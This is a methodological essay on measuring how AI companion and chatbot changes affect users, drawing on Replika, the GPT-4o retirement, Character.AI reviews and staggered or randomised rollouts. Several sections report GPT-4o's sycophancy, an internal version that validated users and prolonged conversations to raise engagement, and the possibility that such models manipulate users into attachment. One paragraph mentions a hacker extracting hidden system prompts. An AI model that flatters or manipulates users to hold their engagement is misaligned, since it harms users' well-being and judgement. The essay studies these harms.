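In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) applied this method to many changes at once. They compiled 30 events on 19 platforms that disrupted people's relationships with AI companions, from shutdowns to new content filters, and analysed Reddit posts and comments around 19 of them. The data cover the period from 90 days before each event to 14 days after it, and include comparison series from forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa. On average, expressions of anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts rose immediately, and grief-related language became more intense. Several outcomes were worse when users lost something that had supported the relationship, or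 when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export old conversations.

Except for shutdowns and complete losses of access, an event qualified only if users had a documented negative reaction. The average therefore describes changes that people complained about, not updates in general. The mental health forum may also be a poor comparison, because upset companion users may post there too. The disruption would then raise the forum's figures as well, and the model would subtract part of the real effect.

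### Replika in February 2023

On 3 February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could access sexual content. Replika strengthened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay worldwide without warning users. Companions that used to flirt now replied "let's change the subject". On 24 March, the company let people who had signed up before February restore their old companion.

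For *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (2024), De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues collected 12,793 posts from Reddit forums with "replika" in their names.

| | 1 January to 2 February | 3 to 28 February |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 3,072 | 9,721 |
| Posts per day | 93 | 374 |
| Posts mentioning mental health problems | 4 (0.13%) | 63 (0.65%) |
| Posts mentioning a refund | 3 (0.10%) | 321 (3.30%) |

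The number of posts per day mentioning mental health problems rose about 20-fold, because posting rose fourfold and the share of posts mentioning such problems rose fivefold. The fivefold figure rests on only four earlier posts, so allowing for chance, the true factor could be anywhere from about two to nearly 20. After the removal, fewer than 1% of posts mentioned such problems.

The researchers found these posts by searching for phrases such as "I want to die" and "I feel alone". This method can count jokes as distress and miss distress that people express in other words. The researchers also read 100 posts related to serious mental health effects. Only 34 explicitly described mental health struggles, but 32 of those blamed changes in Replika. This makes it more plausible that the removal upset these people, though they may have been wrong about the cause.

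The share of distressed posts could also have risen because distressed people increased their posting more than others did. Suppose a forum has 1,000 members, 10 of whom are distressed throughout. Before an update, everyone posts once a month, so 1% of posts come from distressed members. Afterwards, the distressed members post ten times a month and the others three times. Distressed members now write 100 of 3,070 posts, or 3.3%, although the same 10 people are distressed.

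Newcomers can have the same effect, because a removal that makes the news may bring in users who had never posted before, and the angriest or saddest have the most reason to come. Reddit's moderators also posted links to suicide prevention hotlines, which may have encouraged people to write about their mental health. Researchers could reduce these problems by including only people who had posted before February and counting each person once, but they still wouldn't know how the majority who didn't post felt.

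The period after the removal includes Valentine's Day, when people may be more likely to write about rejection, so De Freitas and colleagues also checked the same weeks of 2022. The share of negative posts rose by 11 percentage points in 2023 and fell by one point in 2022. They also checked a different Replika update in June 2023, after which the share fell by four points. The season and a general dislike of updates are therefore poor explanations for the backlash. But these comparisons cover negative posts of every kind, including demands for refunds, and the researchers did not repeat them for posts about mental health.

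De Freitas and colleagues acknowledged that the forum study cannot establish causation, and they added experiments. In one, 320 users of AI companions imagined an update. Those whose imagined companion turned cold scored 51 out of 100 for mourning, compared with 8 for those whose companion stayed the same. The score after the cold update was 39 if the company let people go back to the old companion. In another experiment, people scored 40 when the update was an improvement that let the companion be in love with more than 600 other users at the same time, compared with 14 when nothing changed.

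Random assignment makes it clear that the imagined change caused these differences. But nobody in the experiments lost a companion, and people may misjudge how they would feel. The forum data reflect a real loss, but the sample was not random. Together, the experiments and forum data make it very likely that the removal distressed some users, but they don't show how many.

### GPT-4o and the length of the window

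OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025 and brought GPT-4o back within days after protests under the hashtag #Keep4o. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) gives a timeline of what followed.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | OpenAI makes GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removes GPT-4o |
| Later in August | OpenAI restores GPT-4o as an option |
| 27 September 2025 | The head of ChatGPT confirms that sensitive conversations may switch to another model partway through |
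| 29 January 2026 | OpenAI announces that it will retire GPT-4o |
| 13 February 2026 | OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT |

Including more days in a study of the August replacement averages out more noise. If the daily share of distressed posts varies randomly by one percentage point, an average over four days has a standard error of 0.5 points and an average over 64 days has one of about 0.13. The gain is smaller in practice, because distress on a forum tends to persist from one day to the next. A period of 64 days from 7 August would also include the return of GPT-4o and the switching of sensitive conversations to another model, so the estimate would combine the effects of three changes. Lengthening the period before the change has the same drawback, since four extra months would include the flattering GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April.

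In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) argues that OpenAI often changed GPT-5 without documenting it, so a study lasting weeks would mix reactions to different versions. Naito therefore analysed 150 posts from the first 48 hours after GPT-4o was removed. Of the 74 Japanese posts, 78% expressed emotional attachment, compared with 38% of the 76 English ones. Naito attributes the gap to culture, but more than 90% of the posts came from X, whose Japanese and English users may differ in age or in how they use ChatGPT. A two-day sample also can't show whether the grief lasted, and without posts from before the removal there is no baseline.

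Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, studied 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from 6 to 14 August. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described relying on it for practical purposes such as work. These percentages can't be applied to ChatGPT users in general, because people who were glad to see GPT-4o go had little reason to use the hashtag. The posts also came from only 381 accounts.

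Some of the anger was about how OpenAI made the change. In Lai's data, 28% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice also made demands about users' rights, compared with 15% of other posts. The posts that mentioned a loss of choice were not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. Part of the backlash might therefore have occurred even if nobody had seen GPT-4o as a friend.

Wu followed the movement until March 2026 and collected 61,846 posts from 6,270 accounts. Posting rose rapidly after OpenAI announced the retirement and peaked around the retirement two weeks later. This is a clear case of anticipation, and an interrupted time series that dated the intervention to the retirement on 13 February would include two weeks of protest in its baseline. About 40% of the posts clear enough to classify gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o. Of those, 37% cited trust or the relationship,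 31% its style and the quality of its replies, 29% users' rights and 28% the lack of an equivalent. A language model classified the posts, and Wu's checks on its accuracy are still preliminary.

Only one of these studies of the GPT-5 release, *Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026), used an interrupted time series. It examined r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people with romantic AI companions. The forum's language barely changed at first. But its positivity, on a scale from 0 to 1, had been rising by 0.00017 a day before the release and then fell by 0.00033 a day, or about 0.02 over two months.

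The study had no comparison forum, and the way Lee and colleagues gathered posts may have produced part of this decline. Reddit supplies at most 1,000 posts from each of its lists, so they took the most popular and the newest posts, then added more by the same users. Because they collected the data between October and December 2025, posts from before August are more likely to have come from the popular list, and later ones from the newest list. If popular posts are more cheerful, the forum's mood will seem to decline even if it stayed the same. People also shared far fewer pictures and other creative posts, which had unusually positive language, and wrote more about model changes. The decline may therefore reflect a change in what people discussed more than in how they felt.

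### Whether GPT-4o's successors had less empathy

Many protesters said newer models were cold. Their grief isn't enough to establish this, because people can miss a familiar product even when its replacement is just as good. Keeman and Keeman (2026), in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, tested the models directly. They wrote 14 conversations about mental health and companionship, each with ten fixed user messages, and ran each conversation five times with each of three OpenAI models. Another language model scored the 2,100 replies.

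| Average score out of 10 | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

Empathy did not differ significantly between the models. The newer models were better at recognising crises but more willing to give advice that they should have left to professionals. In one conversation where a 17-year-old disclosed self-harm, GPT-4o's average score for recognising the crisis dropped to 3.6 in the early turns, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8.

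This is only weak evidence that the protesters were wrong. Keeman and Keeman tested GPT-5-mini rather than the full GPT-5. They also used the developer interface, where GPT-4o behaved quite differently from ChatGPT in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues. The first author's company sells the scoring system, and nobody has yet validated it against clinicians' ratings. All three models also scored close to the maximum for empathy, which leaves little room for differences.

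Users may also have missed GPT-4o's sycophancy and called it empathy. In the tests by Kirgis and colleagues, GPT-4o was about twice as sycophantic in ChatGPT as GPT-5. Someone used to constant agreement could notice a real drop in it and describe the new model as cold.

### Reviews of Character.AI

App store reviews may let researchers study many updates without waiting for a scandal, but average ratings can also shift by chance. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (Munira and Manikonda, 2026) matched 210,840 Google Play reviews of Character.AI to the app version in use at the time. It called a version a "shock" if its average rating differed from the previous version's by more than 0.3 stars, which was roughly the average change between versions. If each version had 50 reviews and ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 stars, about a third of versions would differ from the previous one by more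 than 0.3 stars by chance, even if users were equally satisfied with all of them.

Users also choose whether to leave a review, as the researchers acknowledge. Suppose an app has 100,000 users. In a normal month, 600 happy users give it five stars and 400 unhappy users give it one, for an average of 3.4. An update then locks 1,000 people out of their accounts, and 300 of them add one-star reviews to the usual 1,000 reviews. The month's average falls to 2.8, although the update did not affect 99% of users.

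Login problems were a common complaint about Character.AI, along with advertising, content filters and a perceived decline in the quality of conversations. A fall in ratings may therefore have nothing to do with how the characters behaved. The company can also change the model on its servers without releasing a new version of the app, so the most important change may not show up in the version number.

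Some reviewers complained about using the app. Munira and Manikonda found repeated phrases about loneliness and addiction in negative reviews containing the word "mental". These reviews are more relevant to whether the app harms people than protests about a lost feature are, but a search for that word can't show how common the problem is.

### What distress at withdrawal can prove

Even perfect data on the Replika and GPT-4o protests would measure only a withdrawal effect, the difference between how people feel after losing a version and how they would have felt if they had kept it. To learn whether the version had harmed them, we would need to know the exposure effect, the difference between how people feel while using it and how they would have felt if they had never used it. Three invented cases show that we cannot infer anything about the exposure effect from the withdrawal effect.

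| Distress out of 10 | Never used it | Still using it | Just lost it | Exposure effect | Withdrawal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The version helps | 6 | 4 | 7 | −2 | +3 |
| It makes no difference | 4 | 4 | 7 | 0 | +3 |
| It harms | 2 | 4 | 7 | +2 | +3 |

A study of a forum before and after the withdrawal shows a rise from 4 to 7 in every case. It can establish that users were attached to the version and that losing it hurt them. Because companies eventually retire every version, any full account of a version's effects on people should include this harm. But the harm would be just as large if the version had been good for them until then.

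Some people go further and treat the grief as proof of manipulation. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. People grieved when the company withdrew the version.
2. They were therefore strongly attached to it.
3. People become this attached to an assistant only if it bypasses or exploits their judgement.
4. The version therefore manipulated them.

The conclusion depends on premise 3, which none of the studies of these protests tested. There are good reasons to doubt it. De Freitas and colleagues asked 120 Replika users how much they would mourn various losses, on a 100-point scale. Replika scored 64, compared with 47 for a favourite brand and 75 for a pet. People can become attached to anything that comforts them every day, including a pet or an assistant that replies honestly, so mourning its loss doesn't show that it manipulated them.

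A weaker version of the premise is easier to defend. If manipulation makes strong attachment more likely, grief is some evidence of manipulation. Suppose 20% of users become strongly attached to a manipulative assistant and 10% to a warm but honest one. Someone who thought an assistant had a 30% chance of being manipulative should raise that to about 46% on learning that one randomly chosen user was strongly attached to it. The size of the increase depends on the two rates, which nobody has measured.

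OpenAI's own statements give the suspicion some support. According to Wu, the company listed a reduction in unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. This suggests that the model's behaviour affected how much people relied on it, but doesn't show whether the reliance came from flattery, warmth or something else about the model.

Transcripts from before the withdrawal would be better evidence. They could show whether the version made users feel guilty for leaving, discouraged other relationships or endorsed false beliefs, and whether attachment grew after such replies. Needy users may also prompt such replies, so researchers would then need to remove these tactics, keep the assistant equally warm and useful, and see whether people became less attached.

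Researchers could also ask former users months later whether they were glad to have had the attachment. Some participants in Lee and colleagues' survey already preferred GPT-5, and one was pleased that their companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". If many others came to the same view once the shock had passed, it would be easier to argue that GPT-4o had worked against their interests. But they might just have adapted to the new model.

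The release of a version gives more direct evidence about whether it creates attachment. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* dates a rise in posts about attachment to May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o. This was long before the emotional side of chatbot use became a public issue, so later news coverage can't have started the rise. Even proof that the release increased attachment would not show whether the model did so by manipulation.

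### Outages and national bans

An outage takes an assistant away from everyone at once, usually without warning. *AI Downtime as Digital Disruption* (2026) treats the worldwide ChatGPT outage of December 2024 as a natural experiment and examines reactions on Reddit, where people responded with frustration, humour and anxiety, and found ways to cope. These reactions show that some people relied on ChatGPT, but people who barely noticed the outage had little reason to post about it. An outage is also usually too short to show whether people would see more of their friends without a chatbot. The timing of an outage may not be random either, if heavy demand during an exam period helps cause it.

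A national ban could last long enough to show slower effects, and other countries could serve as a comparison. Suppose average loneliness falls by three points in a country that bans an assistant and by one point in its neighbour. If loneliness would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both countries, the ban reduced it by two points. The effect on people who stopped using AI would be larger, because others would get round the ban or switch to another assistant. If half the population stopped and the ban affected nobody else, the average effect on those who stopped would be four points. The Italian order against Replika might have allowed such a comparison, but the company removed erotic roleplay everywhere, so users in the comparison countries were affected too.

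Character.AI's ban on open-ended chat for minors allows a comparison between users aged 17 and a half, who lost access, and users aged 18 and a half, who are much like them but kept it. Researchers could survey both groups before such a ban is announced and again several months after it takes effect. They would need to verify ages, since some minors say they are adults, and find out how many people moved to another app.

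All of these shocks change whether people can use an assistant, not how it behaves. Flattery disappears along with useful answers and the hours people spent chatting. The trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which people became less lonely after two weeks without AI assistants, has the same limitation. Replacing one version with another comes closer to isolating the effect of the assistant's behaviour, because people keep their access while the replies change. But when a company switches everyone on the same day, no similar users remain on the old version for comparison.

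## Staggered and randomised rollouts

If a company gives a new version to some users a few weeks before the rest, the users still waiting can serve as a comparison group, which the company wouldn't have if it switched everyone overnight. They go through the same school holidays, news stories and price changes, but with the old version. How fair the comparison is depends mostly on how the company chose who would wait.

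### Comparing an early group with a late group

Suppose a company releases a new version to an early group in June and to a late group in August, and a classifier flags the following shares of each group's conversations.

| | May | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early group | 2.0% | 2.6% | +0.6 points |
| Late group | 2.1% | 2.4% | +0.3 points |

Difference-in-differences subtracts the late group's change from the early group's:

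effect = (early after − early before) − (late after − late before)

= (2.6 − 2.0) − (2.4 − 2.1) = 0.3 points

An analyst who looked only at the early group would attribute the whole 0.6-point rise to the new version, although flags also rose among people who didn't have it. Someone who compared the two groups only in July would find a difference of 0.2 points and miss that the early group had started lower.

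Roth, Sant'Anna and colleagues (2022), in *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?*, set out the two main assumptions. The first, parallel trends, is that without the new version the average would have changed by the same amount in both groups:

E[Y(old, July) − Y(old, May) | early] = E[Y(old, July) − Y(old, May) | late]

The groups may differ from the start, as long as the difference would have stayed constant without the release. The second assumption is that the release had no effect before it happened. If early users heard in May that a friendlier version was coming and saved their personal questions for it, the early group's starting rate would be too low and the estimated effect too high.

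Not everyone in the early group will use the new version at once. Suppose half of the group's July conversations used it, and none of the late group's did. De Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille (2015), in *Fuzzy Differences-in-Differences*, study cases like this, in which analysts usually divide by the difference in exposure:

effect per exposed conversation = 0.3 / (0.5 − 0) = 0.6 points

The 0.6 estimate assumes that the new version affects only the conversations that use it. If people get used to praise from the new version and start asking the old one for it too, some of the 0.3 points comes from conversations with the old version, so 0.6 is too high.

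Dividing the difference in flags by the difference in exposure becomes riskier if the late group also has some access. Suppose the new version handles 50% of the early group's conversations and raises flags by 0.4 points in each, while it handles 30% of the late group's and raises flags by 1 point in each. Flags then rise by 0.2 points in the early group and 0.3 in the late group. The estimated effect is (0.2 − 0.3) / (0.5 − 0.3) = −0.5, a reduction in flags, although the version raised flags in both groups. To rule this out, the analyst has to assume that the version has the same effect in both groups or find a comparison group whose exposure doesn't change.

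### Checking for parallel trends

The parallel trends assumption is hardest to defend when the groups start far apart. Suppose a company launches a new version first for paying users, whose flagged rate goes from 1.0% to 1.4%, while the rate for free users goes from 3.0% to 3.6%. If the paying users' rate would have risen by the same 0.6 points without the new version, then the new version lowered it by 0.2 points. But if it would have risen by the same proportion, a fifth, it would have reached 1.2%, and the new version raised it by 0.2 points. The four rates aren't enough to tell which is right. Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, therefore finds these comparisons most credible when the groups look alike before the change.

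An event study provides a partial check by calculating the gap between the groups in every period before and after the release. In the first example, the early group was 0.1 points below the late group in May. If it had also been 0.1 points below in February, March and April, the groups were moving together. If it had been 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 points below, the early group was catching up by 0.1 points a month. At that rate it would have been 0.1 points ahead by July without the new version, leaving only 0.1 points to attribute to the release.

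Roth and colleagues warn that these checks often have too little data to detect a difference in trends, so passing one is only weak evidence that the trends match. Publishing only the analyses that pass also introduces bias. Roth and colleagues describe methods that allow for some difference in trends instead of assuming there is none. If the gap had never moved by more than 0.1 points over any two months before the release, an analyst could allow for a movement of that size afterwards and report an effect of 0.2 to 0.4 points, before accounting for sampling error.

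The usual ways of staggering a launch make parallel trends doubtful. If a launch is staggered by subscription and most students use the free version, the mix of free conversations will change more in summer than the mix of paid ones. Launching by region means comparing countries with different holidays, languages and laws, and with only a few regions, a single local event could produce the whole measured difference. A model picker, the menu in which users choose a model, is worse because the choice can depend on the outcome. For example, someone may switch to the new version because the old one often contradicted them.

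A staggered rollout can also finish too quickly to be informative. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering GPT-4o update in April 2025, free users got the earlier version overnight and paying users were due to get it later the same day, according to The Decoder (2025). A gap of less than a day is too short to learn much about users' beliefs or relationships.

### Using already-exposed groups as controls

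Another problem arises when several groups get a version at different times and its effect grows the longer a group has it. In this example, without the new version, 2.0% of conversations would be flagged every month. The new version adds 0.2 percentage points in a group's first month and 0.8 in its second, perhaps because people gradually confide in it more.

| | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
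| Early group, new version from month 2 | 2.0% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Late group, new version from month 3 | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.2% |

Comparing the groups' changes between months 1 and 2 gives the correct estimate of 0.2 points. Between months 2 and 3, flags rise by 0.2 points in the late group and 0.6 in the early group. An analyst who treats the early group as the control will conclude that the new version lowered flags by 0.4 points.

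The standard regression, known as two-way fixed effects, combines both comparisons. It gives each group and each month its own constant and estimates a single effect for the new version. Here that estimate is the average of 0.2 and −0.4, or −0.1, while the true average effect over the three exposed group-months is +0.4.

Roth and colleagues call comparisons with already-exposed groups "forbidden". Newer methods compare only with groups that don't yet have the new version. In this example, these methods could estimate the effect in month 2 but not in month 3, when nobody is left on the old version. To study slow effects, a company has to keep some people on the old version for longer.

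The mistake matters more in some fields than in others. In *How Different are Different Differences-in-Differences?*, Hull (2026) reanalysed 1,430 results from 116 economics papers. The estimate changed sign in 12.0% or 14.9% of comparisons, depending on which newer method replaced the standard regression. Much of this was noise, and Hull puts the chance of a statistically significant result in the wrong direction at only 0.7% to 2.4%.

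*Do Modern Difference-in-Differences Estimators Change Published Findings in Business Research?* (Proserpio, 2026) applied the same approach to 40 papers from two business journals, on subjects including feature launches and platform decisions. The sign changed in 18.0% or 25.1% of comparisons. Disagreement was most common when units entered and left the data and when no group remained permanently unexposed. With so few papers, a single one could shift these figures. However, a typical chatbot launch meets both conditions, because users quit and everyone eventually gets the new version.

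### Facebook's spread across American colleges

The best-known precedent for linking a staggered launch to outside health data is the launch of Facebook, which opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until it opened to the public in September 2006. Students could join only with an email address from a college that already had access.

*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) combines the dates when Facebook reached 775 colleges with more than 430,000 responses to the National College Health Assessment, a survey of students' physical and mental health. The responses come from 17 consecutive waves between 2000 and 2008. The researchers took most of the dates from archived copies of Facebook's front page, which listed the colleges it had reached. To protect privacy, the association that runs the survey matched the dates to the colleges,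 removed the colleges' identities, and gave the researchers only the semester in which Facebook arrived, which produced four groups of colleges.

Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations (standard error 0.033). Braghieri and colleagues equate this to an increase in the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%, or to about 22% of the effect of losing a job on mental health. The effect was strongest among students whose age, sex and other fixed characteristics put them at higher risk of mental illness.

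The survey didn't ask who used Facebook, so the estimate covers everyone at a college, including students who never joined. About 85% of students had joined by September 2005. Dividing the estimate of 0.085 by 0.85 gives an effect of 0.10 per user, which is valid only if Facebook had no effect on the students who hadn't joined. It may have affected them too, for example if they missed parties that their classmates arranged on it.

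In the event study, the gaps between colleges were close to zero before Facebook arrived. After it arrived, four newer methods showed an effect that grew with time, while the standard regression showed a fairly flat one. Braghieri and colleagues attribute the difference to the regression using colleges that already had Facebook as controls.

Eckles is less convinced, because Facebook chose the order of its launches strategically, starting with elite universities and reaching many community colleges last. Students in the first group already had worse mental health, by about as much as the estimated effect. If either the first or the last group is left out, the result is no longer statistically significant, and leaving out the first lowers the estimate to 0.059 (standard error 0.040). The researchers replied that the first group had the longest exposure and more students at risk, so leaving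 it out could lower the estimate even if the effect is real.

Studying Facebook's staggered rollout across colleges deals with reverse causation well, because depressed students couldn't bring Facebook to their college sooner. But the main result from Braghieri and colleagues depends on assuming that mental health at places like Harvard and at community colleges would otherwise have changed in parallel. They also compared students at the same college who had been exposed for different lengths of time, which avoids that assumption, and found that the harm grew with longer exposure.

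Researchers could copy this design where universities or employers introduce an AI assistant for everyone, but on different dates. However, many people already use a free chatbot. If a campus licence raises regular use from 60% to 80%, its average effect will be a fifth of what it would be if use rose from 0% to 100%, and the study will need about 25 times as many people. Like a study of a national ban, it would also measure the effect of access, not of the assistant's behaviour.

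### A/B tests and intention-to-treat

A company that can't release a version to everyone at once can randomise the order in which people receive it. Randomisation then ensures parallel trends, apart from chance differences. Most large platforms already do something similar in A/B tests, where they randomly assign users to two versions and compare the results.

In Meta's tests of its chat characters, Nie and colleagues typically gave each version 10% of traffic and reported two measures of engagement. Breadth was averaged over everyone in a group, while depth was averaged only over people who engaged at all, which reintroduces survivorship bias into a randomised test. Suppose 500 of 1,000 people use the old version and send 20 messages each on average. The new version drives away 100 of them, who would have sent five messages each, and changes nothing for the others. The remaining 400 send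 9,500 messages, or almost 24 each, so depth rises by about 19% although nobody chats more. Breadth would fall in this example, but it rose in seven of Meta's eight tests, so departures alone are unlikely to explain those gains.

An intention-to-treat analysis avoids the selection bias that arises when users switch versions, because it compares everyone by the group they were first assigned to. If 30% of the new-version group use a model picker to return to the old version, they still count as part of the new-version group. Removing them would leave a group with a larger share of people who like the new version. The analysis estimates the effect of offering the new version, which is usually what the company has to decide about. This effect will be smaller than the effect on people who use the new version if those who switch back are unaffected.

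### Random encouragement

A company can't easily force people to chat more or less, but it can encourage them to. ChatGPT now suggests breaks during long sessions, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. A company could show such reminders to a random half of its users. Suppose they reduce average use from 30 to 25 minutes a day and average loneliness by 0.05 points on a ten-point scale. Then

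effect of use = difference in outcome / difference in use = 0.05 / 5 = 0.01 points per minute

A randomly assigned reminder serves as an instrument, meaning that it changes how much people use the AI and affects the outcome only through that use. Because reminders are assigned regardless of how lonely people are, they could help show whether heavier use makes people lonelier, which the four-week ChatGPT trial could not.

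The method fails if the reminder affects loneliness in another way, for instance by suggesting that the user call a friend. It also assumes that reminders don't make some people chat more out of annoyance. Even if both assumptions hold, the estimate applies only to people who respond to a reminder, which may exclude the most dependent users.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

A company can run a randomised test and still release a harmful version, as OpenAI did with its flattering update. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that the update combined several changes, intended among other things to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward in training. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward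 signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries, working with a team from the newspaper, interviewed more than 40 current and former employees. They report that before the release, engineers made many candidate versions and tried a handful on some users. One version, known internally as HH, stood out. Four employees said users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought HH "felt off" because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to validate the user.

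OpenAI's own account matches this on the main points. The company's offline evaluations generally looked good, the small number of users in the A/B tests seemed to like the model, and some expert testers had doubts. None of the pre-release checks tested specifically for sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because of the positive signals from users, and now calls this the wrong decision.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
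|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI begins to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | OpenAI completes the release |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI changes the system prompt late at night to reduce the flattery |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins a full return to an earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |

Nothing in these accounts suggests that the randomisation failed. OpenAI measured ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and patterns of use, and flattery can improve all three. A larger test would only have made the company more certain that people liked HH. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

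The public backlash is also consistent with the A/B test. The test averages over a random sample of users, while complaints come from people annoyed enough to post. Most users may have enjoyed HH while a vocal minority hated it and a third, quieter group was harmed.

With the same random assignment, OpenAI could have run a sycophancy classifier on both groups' conversations and surveyed their users some weeks later. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) recommends separating a system's behaviour, people's patterns of use and what happens to them in this way. Using a classifier in a live test would also capture how users changed their messages in response to HH, which conversation replay leaves out.

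The choice of comparison was another weakness. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that Hill and Valentino-DeVries also count as sycophantic. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said that the last couple of updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic. If the A/B test compared HH with GG, it could measure only the flattery that HH added, and it would show no difference if the two versions were equally harmful.

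OpenAI has since promised to block releases over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when A/B tests look good. It also plans to let volunteers try some versions early, though they may be more critical or more enthusiastic than ordinary users. *SAGE* (2026) describes a similar safeguard in an automated system that improves a chatbot's prompts. The system excludes any candidate that does worse on offline tests of safety or sycophancy. It then tests the rest for about 48 hours and picks the one that most increases the share of users who return the next day. Such a filter could have stopped HH. But repeating this cycle many times may select for any kind of pressure that the filter doesn't detect, such as making users feel guilty for leaving.

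### Tests that last for months

A long-run holdout keeps a random group on the old version after everyone else has moved to the new one. It can detect slow effects, such as a user gradually losing touch with friends. However, *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement* (2026) notes that business platforms often can't keep a control group on an old model, because of maintenance costs and because users would have different experiences of the same product. Even short tests have to share the available users. *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) describes a programme in which each test takes seven days and a typical one can compare only a few of the candidates that teams would like to try.

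Short tests are usually a good guide to long-term engagement. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most participants thought effects rarely change direction over time. In 200 tests at Netflix, the decision after two weeks would have matched the decision after two months 95% of the time.

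Content quality is one of the exceptions, and it may be the closest parallel to flattery. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with weaker quality controls, including weaker controls on clickbait. After a month these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube demoted "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, viewing time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than the holdout group's. Flattery could likewise please people at first and put them off later.

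Even a two-year test can mislead if it measures only engagement, because a person who has become dependent on an assistant will keep using it. A company would have to survey both groups about their relationships, beliefs and regrets. If more people leave or stop answering in one group, Lee bounds can show how much this could change the estimated effect.

Longer holdouts are also harder to interpret because the main group keeps receiving updates. A year-long holdout measures the effect of a series of versions. Short tests, however, include too many very active users, since people who open the app once a month may never enter a seven-day test.

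### Separating flattery from the rest of a version

A randomised test of HH against an older version would estimate the combined effect of the changes in its training rewards, its use of memory and perhaps its instructions. Fortune (2025) reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the hidden system prompts from before and after the rollback. The earlier prompt told ChatGPT to "match the user's vibe", and he presented the later one as a revision. If he was right, the rollback changed the instructions as well as the model.

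To isolate the effect of flattery, researchers have to vary it and keep everything else as similar as possible. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants over time. The sycophantic assistant affected how people experienced contact with other humans. Its effect on their emotional well-being did not differ from that of the other two, so a test that measured only mood would have missed the harm.

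An instruction to flatter may also make replies warmer or longer. Researchers can separate flattery from warmth by testing four versions: warm and flattering, warm and frank, cool and flattering, and cool and frank. If people become overconfident with both flattering versions but neither frank one, warmth can't explain the result. Researchers should also check that the replies differ as planned and that nobody updates the model during the study.

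### How many users a test needs

Rare harms require very large tests. Let *p*₁ be the share of people harmed with the old version and *p*₂ the share with the new one. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

| Share harmed with the old version | Increase to detect | Users in each group |
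|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 20% | 21,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 23,500 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 20% | 430,000 |
| 1 in 6,000 | 20% | 2.6 million |

The largest companies can reach these numbers if a classifier can detect the harm in conversations. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users when OpenAI withdrew the update, so a group with 10% of them would have had 50 million people. Surveys are more difficult because, if 5% of people respond, getting 430,000 answers per group requires 8.6 million invitations, and those who respond may not be typical.

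Counting conversations instead of people makes a test look more precise than it is, because conversations with the same person resemble each other. If each user has ten conversations whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.2, those ten contain only as much information as about 3.6 independent conversations (10 / (1 + 9 × 0.2)).

A company can make a survey much smaller if it knows who is at risk. Suppose all the harm falls on 2% of users, so that a rate of 1 in 1,000 overall is 1 in 20 among them. Detecting a 20% increase in that rate then takes about 8,200 vulnerable people in each group. The company must identify them before it assigns versions.

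### Consent and risk to participants

A test that detects harm has usually harmed some of the people in it. If each group has 430,000 people and the new version raises the rate of harm from 1 in 1,000 to 1.2 in 1,000, the test would harm about 86 people who would otherwise have been fine. Releasing the same version to 500 million people without a test would harm about 100,000. This is a strong argument for testing before a full release, and for rules that stop a test early if serious harm appears.

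A company that already has good reason to think a version is dangerous should fix it before testing it. It can often learn as much by randomising a safer change, such as less flattery or more reminders to take a break, as by testing a riskier one. If a release would happen anyway, randomly delaying it for some users also exposes fewer people than launching it to everyone immediately.

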